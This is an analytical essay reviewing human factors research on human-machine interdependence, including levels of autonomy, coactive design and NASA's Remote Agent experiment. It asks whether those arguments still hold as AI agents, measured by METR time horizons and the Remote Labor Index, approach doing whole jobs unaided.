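# Does human-machine interdependence still matter when AI can do whole jobs unaided?

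## The joint-activity view of automation

Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment and how to design equipment for them. The field emerged around the First World War, when industrial designers began to take the human operator into account, and it took up automation during and just after the Second. Early researchers compared the strengths of people and machines, hoping to assign each task to whichever did it better. Since about 2000, a group of researchers, many of them at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, has argued that work does not divide up this way. They hold that no machine is simply autonomous, that automation changes people's work instead of replacing it, and that safety depends on how well people and machines support each other. Their position, the joint-activity view, is that designers should understand machine work as activity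 shared with others and stop ranking machines by their independence from people.

The best-known ranking comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which studied how an operator could remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. It set out ten ways of splitting a decision between the operator and a computer. In the condensed version that later writers copied, at level 1 the person decides and does everything without the computer's help. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Sheridan and Verplank thought the technology of 1978 could not produce a fully autonomous machine for one-of-a-kind undersea tasks, and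 the middle levels were a way to get some of the benefits without one. Their table covered a single step in a decision, but other researchers applied it to whole machines and missions. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) made much of the case against the scale in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. They doubted that the levels form a real order. A computer that only lists the options ranks near the bottom, but it may hold most of the power if it filters the list and the person has no other way to learn what the options are. A machine's rank also depends on how narrowly the task is defined, and almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest held by the US military research agency DARPA, were fully autonomous at getting round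 a set course but possibly nowhere near it at going out for groceries. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning the debate over levels. Its report prompted the fullest statement of the joint-activity view's complaints, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013).

### Two senses of autonomy

According to Bradshaw and colleagues, part of the trouble is that "autonomy" has two meanings. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage a task without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control while it works. A robot vacuum cleaner that can do a room unaided is self-sufficient at vacuuming, whether or not its owner lets it choose when to start. A machine can have much more of one than the other. For example, a machine around level 6 can work out the options, choose one and act on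 it, but only if a person asks it to and does not object. It is wholly self-sufficient at the task but has almost no self-directedness, so a rating of six out of ten does not describe either property.

Bradshaw and colleagues drew a chart with self-sufficiency along the bottom and self-directedness up the side. Each corner is named after a problem. Where both are low, the problem is burden, because people have to closely direct a machine that can do little for itself. Where the machine is capable but has little freedom, the problem is under-reliance. The early Mars rovers were in this corner, since they could do more on their own than NASA let them do. A large team of engineers micromanaged them because a failure would have cost so much. The opposite mistake is over-trust, giving a machine a lot of freedom in a situation it can't handle.

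Most designers want to end up in the remaining corner, where the machine has both high capability and a lot of freedom. Bradshaw and colleagues think they should move towards it along the diagonal, giving a machine more freedom as it becomes more capable. But they label that corner "not well understood", because a machine there may do its task well and still leave the people around it unable to tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. David Woods, a co-author, calls this "strong silent automation". Making the machine more capable does not solve the problem, which lies in the communication between the machine and everyone else. The article adds that only people answer for the consequences and decide how much authority a machine gets, so someone who cannot follow the machine's work may still be responsible for it.

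### Joint activity

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, an earlier article by Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), discusses what should pass between people and machines. It draws on the work of the linguist Herbert Clark, who studied conversation as something people do together. In Clark's comparison with music, a pianist may play the same notes in a solo and in a duet, but the duet also requires listening to the other player, keeping time with them and adjusting to what they do. Klein and colleagues define joint activity as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with one another, and they list four requirements for it.

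The participants need an agreement to work together, usually unspoken, which the authors call the Basic Compact. Each compromises somewhat on their own immediate goals for the sake of the shared ones, and anyone who intends to drop out must let the others know. Drivers have such a compact. Someone rushing a passenger to hospital may have good reason to break it, and turns on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving. The participants must also be able to predict one another, and to redirect one another as conditions change. They also need common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share.

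People have to work continually to maintain common ground, even when they share a display. At an Army exercise that the authors watched, someone entered a critical event on a large screen that everybody could see. The brigade commander could not tell whether a particular staff officer had noticed it, and so called the officer to make sure.

The ten challenges apply these requirements to an "agent", which in 2004 could mean a robot or a piece of software. The agent must keep to a compact and signal when it no longer can, model what its partners are doing, behave predictably, take direction, make its status and intentions clear, read other people's signals, negotiate over goals, plan collaboratively, help direct attention to what matters, and limit the effort that coordination takes. The cautionary examples came from airliners. Flight management systems, the computers that steer an aircraft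 along its route, often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing and would do next. Automation can also compensate for a developing fault, such as ice on one wing, without alerting the crew until it is close to the limit of what it can correct, so the crew takes over late and unprepared.

Some of the demands conflict. As Klein and colleagues pointed out, a machine that adapts to its operator may become harder for the operator to predict. Coordination always takes time and effort, because it involves signalling, monitoring and waiting.

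### Interdependence, and how to design for it

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives the most exact account of what ties the participants together. It defines capacity as the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone needs to do an activity competently alone. A party that lacks some of this is dependent, and interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties to a joint activity use to manage such dependencies. Johnson and colleagues consider plain mutual dependence too simple a definition for what they had observed between people and machines. But a simpler contrast, which is not theirs, is useful for discussing machines that can do whole jobs. In this simpler sense, two parties are interdependent when each relies on the other to get the work done or to do it well. If people rely on a machine that does not rely on them, the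 dependence is one-sided.

Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog makes up for the person's inability to see, but it has to learn from the person where to go. Remedying one dependence has created another in the opposite direction. The researchers expect this to happen often, which is one reason they distrust any plan that only divides tasks between people and machines.

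Johnson and colleagues divide dependencies into hard and soft. A hard dependency is one the activity cannot happen without. Moving goods by rail, for example, requires both a wagon to hold them and an engine to pull it. A soft dependency is an opportunity to do the work better, faster or more reliably. One colleague might tell another that it has started to rain, or offer to collect a prescription while passing the chemist, even though the other could manage alone. They suggest that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies, though this is an impression from their own observations and they give no measurements. The distinction matters a good deal for very capable machines, because a machine that can do everything a task requires has no hard dependence on people for that task but could still have soft ones.

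To support either kind, a designer has to provide three things, each in both directions between human and machine. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase show all three.

- Observability means that each party can perceive and interpret what matters about the other's state and the state of the work. The person at the bottom says "my grip is slipping", and the person at the top hears it and knows what it means.
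- Predictability means that each party acts regularly enough for the other to plan around. The person walking backwards can take the next step because the other one will not suddenly speed up.
- Directability is how readily one party can change what the other is doing. "Stop" has to work, and so does a milder hint such as "there's a lamp behind you".

Too much information can be as much of a problem as too little. Johnson and colleagues ask only that people and machines be able to see, anticipate and intervene in each other's work enough to support the relationships the designer has chosen. Coactive design is their method for working out how much is enough. The designer breaks the work into small parts and lists the capacities each part needs, then records who could perform it, how reliably, and who could help. The resulting table shows who needs to see what, who needs to anticipate what,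 and who must be able to intervene.

IHMC used the method in 2013 in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest in which operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and open a valve, and get into a car and drive it. DARPA restricted the data link to encourage autonomous solutions, but the IHMC team accepted the penalty for heavier communication so that the operator could stay involved. The team did try to automate one part of the hose task by recording a successful grasp as a script for the robot to replay. The script failed repeatedly. The robot could not check its own grip, and the script did not let the operator check it either. The team then rebuilt the scripts so that the operator could preview each move and change, repeat or skip it. In the five scored hose runs, the team used 50 scripts, half of which ran without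 intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

IHMC came first of 26 teams, scoring 52 points out of 60, while the runner-up scored 39. This is fairly good evidence that the approach can produce a working system under pressure, but weaker evidence that it works better than other approaches, because the teams also differed in their engineers, their software and how well they could make a robot walk.

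### Seven myths, three of them central

Bradshaw and colleagues blame badly designed machines on seven beliefs, the "deadly myths" of their paper's title. Four concern the idea of autonomy. The first is that autonomy has only one dimension, when it has at least the two shown in their chart. The second is that levels of autonomy give a scientific basis for planning what to build. The third is that autonomy is a "widget", a part one can install, when it describes how a machine, a task and a situation fit together. The fourth is that autonomous systems are autonomous. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that no machine or person is competent in every situation. Even a Navy SEAL, who seems the model of independence, relies throughout on a team, which relies on the wider operation.

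The other three beliefs are about what happens to people as machines improve, and they are the most relevant to machines that can do whole jobs.

The fifth myth is that full autonomy, once achieved, ends the need for people and machines to collaborate. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that in a fast-moving group with shifting goals, few things could be more troublesome than a coworker who is perfectly able to perform tasks alone but has no idea how to coordinate with anyone. They grant that keeping people out can make sense in some settings, such as certain manufacturing jobs. But skilled people had crucial roles in all the hardest deployments up to 2013, such as military drones, planetary rovers and disaster robots, and Bradshaw and colleagues deny that those people were there only to make up for the machines' shortcomings. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) makes the stronger claim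 that machines need more collaborative skill as they become more intelligent. It gives the example of pilots, who usually need longer training to qualify on more advanced airliners than on earlier models.

The sixth myth is that machines with more autonomy will work as simple substitutes for human ability, or as multipliers of it. This is close to what researchers in the field call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that help of any kind changes the task. A household robot may do many things on its own, but its owner now has to set its goals and monitor its progress. This work needs different skills, and there may be no less of it than before.

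The seventh is that full autonomy is both possible and always desirable. Bradshaw and colleagues consider it "barely possible" in the sense people usually intend. They question its desirability by citing what Woods and Erik Hollnagel called the law of stretched systems, which holds that organisations use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace, so people's workload does not fall in proportion to the gain in efficiency. They also list problems that tend to come with automation, including more activities to track, new skills to learn, and people who no longer have enough context to make the decisions that fall to them.

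### AI agents

These arguments were based on autopilots, rovers, thermostats and robots that could not detect whether they were holding a hose. An AI agent, by contrast, is built around a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text that can interpret instructions and write replies or computer code. The agent works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes agents that can take in a task, plan the steps and carry them out, in software or in the physical world. Agents can also divide work among themselves.

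This bears on the joint-activity view in two ways. First, several of the ten challenges looked remote in 2004, when Klein and colleagues thought that no automation in existence or in prospect could enter fully into the compacts that people make with each other. The best they could imagine was an agent that joined a team as a young child or a novice might, taking words literally and missing nuance. An agent that people can question and redirect in ordinary language might meet some of those challenges. Second, a whole job includes noticing what needs doing, doing it, coordinating with others and handling surprises. If an agent can do all of that, it is no longer obvious what hard dependencies on people would remain.

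Researchers still use the older theory. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) bases its scales for how cooperative people find an AI partner on common ground, mutual predictability and directability. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to projects that run for weeks, with people and agents contributing at different times. They imagine a scientific team in which one researcher sets the hypothesis, another oversees the data, an agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the result. All of them can open the same files, but a plan stored in a file can stay the same while the project changes, and an agent that follows the plan may then do work that no longer fits. The brigade commander faced the same difficulty over a shorter time. Lindley and colleagues argue that agents may change how the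 work is distributed, but that everyone involved still needs a compatible understanding of it. They draw on two studies of teams and on their own experience with agents, and present the cases as illustrations, not as a test.

Their claim that coordination is necessary can be read in two ways. It may be necessary because several parties share the work, in which case better machines do not remove the need. Or it may have been necessary largely because each machine could do only part of the work, in which case the need should shrink as agents do more of it.

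## Which arguments depend on machines being limited

Bradshaw and colleagues had at least five reasons for expecting people and machines to go on needing each other, but their article does not separate these reasons. Some depend on what machines could not do in 2013 and weaken as machines improve. Others concern how people organise work or who is responsible for it, and better machines do not affect these reasons in the same way.

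### The five arguments

The argument from asymmetry is that machines doing complex work will need people, because such work requires adaptability that even the brightest machines have only within narrow limits. Adaptability comes from having many ways of reasoning, observing closely, learning, and noticing what matters in context, and people have these abilities in a general form. Bradshaw and colleagues expected this asymmetry to last "for the foreseeable future". They accepted that a machine might reason very deeply, and doubted only that it would do so across many kinds of problem. A U.S. Air Force report on autonomy also limited its claim to the foreseeable future. The report described autonomy as unlikely to work perfectly for every function in that period, and predicted that airmen would continue to interact with it.

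The argument from limits starts from the claim that no machine or person is competent in every situation, so each will eventually need help. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a household thermostat, which regulates the temperature of a living room well enough but would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. They add that designers usually build software for a fixed set of tasks and goals, so it may perform very well until the context changes and then fail badly.

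The argument from changed work, made against the substitution myth, is that a machine cannot simply take a person's place, because automating one task alters the tasks around it. Even a word processor changes the work of writing an essay, making it quicker but only while the power is on. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) go further and deny that automation leaves operators with less to do.

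The argument from coordination applies to work that several parties share. When goals shift quickly, each party's actions affect what the others should do next, so a machine working with them must be able to coordinate, however well it performs alone.

The last argument is that somebody has to be responsible for what a machine does, and only people can be what Bradshaw and colleagues call "problem holders". So a person must stay connected to the machine's work, at least by authorising it.

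| Argument | Does greater capability weaken it? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Yes, directly. Each gain in generality removes part of the need for people. | A machine that handles unfamiliar situations as well as experienced people do, across a whole job |
| Limits | Hardly. The machine needs help less often, but it still cannot cope with everything. | A machine that never needs outside help, which no finite trial could establish |
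| Changed work | It does not weaken the claim that work changes. It does weaken the claim that people have as much to do as before. | Surrounding tasks that stay the same after automation or, for the claim about quantity, a lasting fall in total human effort |
| Coordination | Not while people and machines share the work. A machine that takes over all of it removes the need. | Teams that do just as well on fast-changing shared work when their machine cannot coordinate |
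| Responsibility | No, because it depends on law and custom. | An accepted way of holding machines themselves to account |

The asymmetry argument weakens as machines become more general. In 2013 its second premise was a safe description of almost any machine. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that researchers used to assume an AI system did a specific task, failed in ways they could characterise, and worked under direct human oversight, and that AI agents have upset these assumptions. Agents may still be less general than humans, but nobody can now assume so. Johnson and Vera's fallback is that machine intelligence differs from the human kind and shows no sign of converging on it, so each may keep its own strengths. But this difference makes people necessary only if they are better at something the job requires.

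The limits argument still holds, but it doesn't show that a machine needs human help in every job. A machine outside its range needs help from something with a different range, which could be another machine. A machine with many limits could also do bookkeeping for years without reaching any of them, because no job contains every situation. The responsibility argument has a similar gap, because people are often responsible for work they have not followed, as factory owners are for goods they have never seen.

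### A contractor who needs one line

Imagine a contractor, human or machine, that can turn a one-line brief into faultless work. A homeowner writes "extend the kitchen into the garden", goes away, and comes back to a finished kitchen. The contractor has asked no questions and sent no reports.

The asymmetry argument does not apply here, because the contractor has every ability the job requires. The contractor may be bad at other kinds of work, as the limits argument implies, but the homeowner does not need that work done. The need for coordination depends on who else is around. A contractor on an empty site can work without telling anyone anything, but if the family is living in the house and an electrician is due on Tuesday, somebody needs to know when the power will be off.

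Most of the remaining dependence comes from deciding what would count as a "faultless" job. A one-line request does not settle the budget, the height of the worktops or how much of the garden to give up. The contractor may know the family well enough to fill in the rest, but that common ground must have come from the family somehow. Without it, the contractor may build a sound kitchen that the family doesn't want. The family may not know some of their preferences until they have stood in the half-built room. So the homeowner's work has changed from supervising builders to deciding what to ask for, and the contractor still relies on the homeowner for that. The homeowner also authorised the job and will have to answer to the neighbours if the wall is in the wrong place.

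These dependencies are real but slight. If the contractor is as good as the story assumes, having the homeowner on site every day would not improve the kitchen. So close human involvement is not necessary in principle. But such a contractor may not exist, and a real client would also need a way to check that the work was faultless.

### Remote Agent

NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed Remote Agent, AI software for running a spacecraft that people could not supervise closely. Bradshaw and colleagues mention it as an early system that deliberately kept people out of the loop. Signals take so long to reach a distant spacecraft that controllers on Earth may respond too late to deal with an urgent fault or take an unexpected opportunity for science.

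Controllers usually send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands, but they could give the Remote Agent software goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. One of its programs turned the goals into a plan. A second, the executive, broke the plan into commands and sent them. A third compared the sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to diagnose faults and suggest repairs.

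The Remote Agent software took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft on 17 May 1999. When the team simulated a camera switch stuck on, the software made a new plan that allowed for it. It then photographed asteroids for navigation while the spacecraft could not communicate with Earth. But the next morning it failed to turn off the ion engine because two parts of its plan-execution software were each waiting for the other. This had never happened in about 3,000 runs on the ground, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

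The spacecraft was in no danger. Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, recorded in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the operations team avoided anything that might compromise the diagnosis and sent commands to learn more about the software's state. The team then stopped the experiment and identified the bug by late afternoon. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) recount in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that engineers prepared a new six-hour test overnight to cover the remaining objectives. It ran that Friday. A lost message left Remote Agent with incorrect information about the engine's state, luckily without serious consequences, and the experiment met all its objectives.

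The stall is a clear case of a machine reaching its limits and needing help. In 1999 the help had to come from people, but a second program that could read the telemetry and the code might have made the same diagnosis.

The controllers' work changed too. Bernard and colleagues called writing goals a "black art" that only one or two people on the team could perform. The team watched the software around the clock, built displays to follow it, and ran a copy of the planner on the ground. Any first trial would need much of this work, so it is a poor guide to how much people would have to do in routine use.

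Some of the displays were useful within hours. Soon after the start, the planner began searching for a plan differently than it had in ground tests, which worried the team. The spacecraft turned out to have a different file of asteroid targets from the one on the ground, so the planner was correctly solving a slightly different problem. A display of the planner's progress helped the team work this out. Without it, they would have found it harder to tell a harmless difference from a fault.

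Responsibility stayed with the mission managers. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely, and Nayak and colleagues say the ease of recovering control helped persuade the managers to let it fly. After the stall, the managers agreed to the six-hour test but refused to let the team send up the corrected code, because it hadn't been tested enough.

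But the test took place under easier conditions than the ones Remote Agent was meant for. People could watch it, query it and take days to fix it. On a more distant spacecraft, nobody on Earth could help in time with a fault that needed a response within seconds, so the machine would have to handle it alone. People would set its goals and repair its software at a slower pace.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

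A critic could object that nothing would ever count against the joint-activity view. The contractor needed a brief and Remote Agent needed goals, so both relied on people. Johnson and Vera treat the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, similarly. The original model bumped around at random. The later 980 model mapped the room, showed its owner which areas were clean or dirty, reported when it had finished, and let the owner schedule its work. Johnson and Vera conclude that a machine has interdependencies with people even when the task is simple enough for it to do alone. If scheduling a vacuum cleaner counts as interdependence, no machine that anybody uses could be a counterexample.

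The objection is fair if the view is only that some dependence between people and machines always remains. This weak thesis is almost certainly true, but it is of little use to a designer. The strong thesis is that performance and safety depend on close human involvement. This could turn out to be false, and researchers could test it by running the same system with people closely involved and with people present only at the beginning and the end, then comparing the errors, accidents and costs.

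The weak thesis is easily mistaken for the strong one. Bradshaw and colleagues quote with approval a Defense Science Board sentence that contains both. The claim that people supervise all machines to some degree is the weak thesis. The further claim that the best capabilities come from people and machines collaborating is close to the strong thesis and needs its own evidence.

The arguments from limits and responsibility support only the weak thesis. The argument from asymmetry supports the strong thesis for as long as the asymmetry lasts, and the argument from coordination supports it where people and machines share the work. The argument from changed work establishes neither thesis, because people's work can change while they still depend on a machine that doesn't depend on them.

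Bradshaw and colleagues did not apply the strong thesis to everything. They accepted that it can make sense to keep people out of some manufacturing jobs, and they wanted machines to be more independent when unsupervised activity is "desirable or necessary". They do not explain what sets the manufacturing jobs apart. Plausibly, there is little to coordinate because a production line has stable goals and few surprises, and the factory can keep people out of the machine's way. If so, the exception could grow as more capable machines routinely handle situations that earlier ones could not, although clients could still change their minds.

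### Whether better machines need more teamwork

Johnson and Vera defend something close to the strong thesis, and they expect the need for teamwork to grow as machines improve. *The Case for Teamwork* (2019), a letter to the magazine that published their article, pointed out that researchers had already spent three decades making the case for machines as teammates. The question here is whether Johnson and Vera's examples still support that case when the machines are much better.

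Johnson and Vera's most detailed example is the US Navy's littoral combat ship, which its designers hoped would more or less sail itself. In 2019 it needed about 55 sailors, roughly a third of the crew of a slightly larger frigate. But those sailors trained for 18 months instead of six, were 30 years old on average instead of 21, and could not come from the Navy's most junior ranks. The ship achieved only about a third of a frigate's mission goals, in proportion to its crew. Johnson and Vera say that the automation performed as promised and that the difficulty came from how it changed the crew's roles. The ship is good evidence that automation changes people's work, but weaker evidence that better machines need more teamwork, because the sailors had to do all the adapting to problems that the automation could not solve.

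The figures on self-driving cars have the same weakness and are also out of date. According to Johnson and Vera, the best cars in 2017 would have had an accident about every 50,000 miles without their safety drivers, while human drivers had an injury accident about every 1.5 million miles. This comparison makes the cars look worse because it counts all of their accidents but only the human drivers' accidents that hurt someone. Johnson and Vera also thought it significant that Tesla was already selling cars that assisted a driver, while Waymo, which wanted to remove the driver, had no commercial product. Waymo has since opened a driverless taxi service.

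A planning tool for NASA's Mars rovers is a better example. Engineers entered 500 to 700 activities, with about as many constraints, and pressed a button marked "Plan All", and the software returned an optimal plan for the day. The engineers called it "the blender" because it rearranged everything so thoroughly that they found the plan extremely difficult to check or modify. The scientists also had constraints in mind that the software could not represent exactly. The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place, but the designers went further and changed the algorithm so that it would disturb people's choices as little as possible. Engineers could then make plans much faster than anyone had expected, and NASA used the tool on later missions.

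A more powerful optimiser would not have solved this problem by itself, because some of the information it needed was in the scientists' heads. The contractor with the one-line brief is in the same position. When people know something about what they want that the machine doesn't, the machine has to find it out, and it has more to find out as it makes more of the decisions.

Lou and colleagues add that an understanding between a person and an AI agent may not last, since the agent can revise its plan halfway through and its developer can update the model behind it. They conclude that coordinating with agents takes continual effort, though their article is a commentary and offers this more as a reason for research than as a finding. Still, greater capability plausibly increases the need for teamwork when it brings a machine into work that others share. If the machine takes over all the shared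 work, the only person left for it to coordinate with may be the one who wanted the work done.

### Levels as a measure of involvement

To test the strong thesis, researchers need a way to describe how closely people are involved, and levels of automation are an obvious candidate. The engineer David Kaber opened a 2018 journal issue on the subject with a qualified defence of levels. Jamieson and Skraaning describe and dispute his defence in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Kaber admitted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but he thought levels were "handy" and that researchers should be reluctant to discard them without a replacement. He wanted finer-grained descriptions of how people respond at each level.

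Mica Endsley, writing in the same issue, also found levels useful but wanted a broader model. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, summarises her proposal, in which the level of automation is one variable alongside others such as the interface. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying some parts of the approach and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan defended the levels more modestly, explaining that they were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation" (reported in Canellas and Haga, 2020).

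Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels of automation predict much about complex work. They found that only four of the 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis had used participants who were not students, and they added an experiment of their own with licensed nuclear plant operators. Across these five, the rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance on the main task was positive in one, negative in another and zero in the other three. Five experiments are too few to show that the amount of human involvement makes no difference, but they don't clearly support the strong thesis either.

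Practitioners have also had trouble with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that gave their pilots rigid definitions of the levels and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in different combinations, which can't all be ranked from least to most automated.

Levels of autonomy can still serve as a rough description. Remote Agent's engineers set out to show that controllers could command it at different levels, from running a traditional sequence of commands to making its own plans on board. Kaber recommends using levels early in a project to identify which functions people and machines could each perform, then using coactive design to work out the details and test prototypes.

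## How close AI agents are to doing whole jobs unaided

According to the argument from asymmetry, close human involvement is necessary only while people are better than machines at something a job requires. How long that lasts depends on what AI agents can do. Most tests of these agents cover tasks, a few cover projects, and hardly any cover whole jobs. A task is a self-contained piece of work with a clear end, such as fixing a bug that crashes a program. A project, such as building a booking site for a hotel, combines many tasks and has to satisfy a client whose instructions leave things out. A whole job continues after the project ends. Someone looking after the booking site has to notice that guests are giving up halfway, decide whether this matters more than the slow search page, agree on a change with the hotel's staff, and cope when the payment company changes its system overnight.

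### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a person. It measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

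METR first times people on the tasks it gives to AI agents. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their pay as $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. If METR has no usable times for a task, it uses an estimate.

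The agent then attempts each task several times, and a scoring program passes or fails each attempt. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task and p is the agent's chance of success. The fit finds the two other numbers: h, the 50% horizon, and b, the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other level of reliability, a formula that Alexander Barry of METR sets out in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

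p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

If h is 40 hours and b is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 4 hours, because 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power of 1/0.6 is about 0.1. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a working week would therefore have an 80% chance only on tasks that take a person half a day. This slope is realistic. Barry's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, were 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.6. The same formula puts the 99% horizon of the 40-hour agent at about one minute, but METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

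An agent's 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR examined the results of an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A manager who knew in advance which tasks were in which group could safely delegate a good deal, but the horizon does not provide that information.

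### Tasks as long as a working week

In METR's first data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The doubling has since sped up. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) later wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by March and that her forecast looked much too cautious.

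METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added tasks far longer than the earlier ones, and some that were more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

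For the update, METR also tested agents on work that calls for judgement, and they did less well. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar", so judgement is improving too. Developers can train models most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A choice of research direction can't be checked this way, or can be checked only months later, and the same is true of much of the work of noticing what needs doing.

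It is unclear how literally to take "a working week". In January 2026, METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that lasted eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Adding longer tasks helps, but the human times for those are also estimates. When people are timed, speed bonuses and the practice of counting only successful attempts make tasks look shorter than they are, but the hired professionals' unfamiliarity with the work makes tasks look longer than they would be for someone who does that work every day.

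The most careful statistical critique of METR's time horizons is *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Dropping the assumption changes the estimates for systems of GPT-4's generation but has little effect on those for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the same relation between time and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer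 than about 30 hours, where the newest horizons lie.

The rate at which AI agents' time horizons are growing is better established than their current length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

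It is also hard to use a horizon to predict how an agent would handle a week in a job. In the worked example, the agent has a 72% chance of completing an eight-hour task. If it had to do five such tasks in a row and its failures were independent, it would complete all five only about 20% of the time. Yet the same curve gives it a 50% chance on one 40-hour task. The two figures can differ because the curve averages over tasks the agent nearly always completes and tasks it nearly never does. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that researchers cannot tell from such a curve how the risk of failure changes during a task, and that they need repeated runs to find out. In a job, early mistakes also carry over into later work, unless someone catches them.

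METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks come mostly from three technical fields and suit a newcomer with no background knowledge. They are also "cleaner" than most paid work, with nearly complete instructions and results that a program can score.

### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on less tidy work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale Labs built it from 240 projects that clients commissioned from freelancers, in fields including architecture, video, graphic design, audio and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

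When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and its Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since released newer models, so 15.8% probably understates what agents can do now. Human level on this index is presumably below 100%, because a second professional would not match the first on every project, but it is still likely to be far above 16%.

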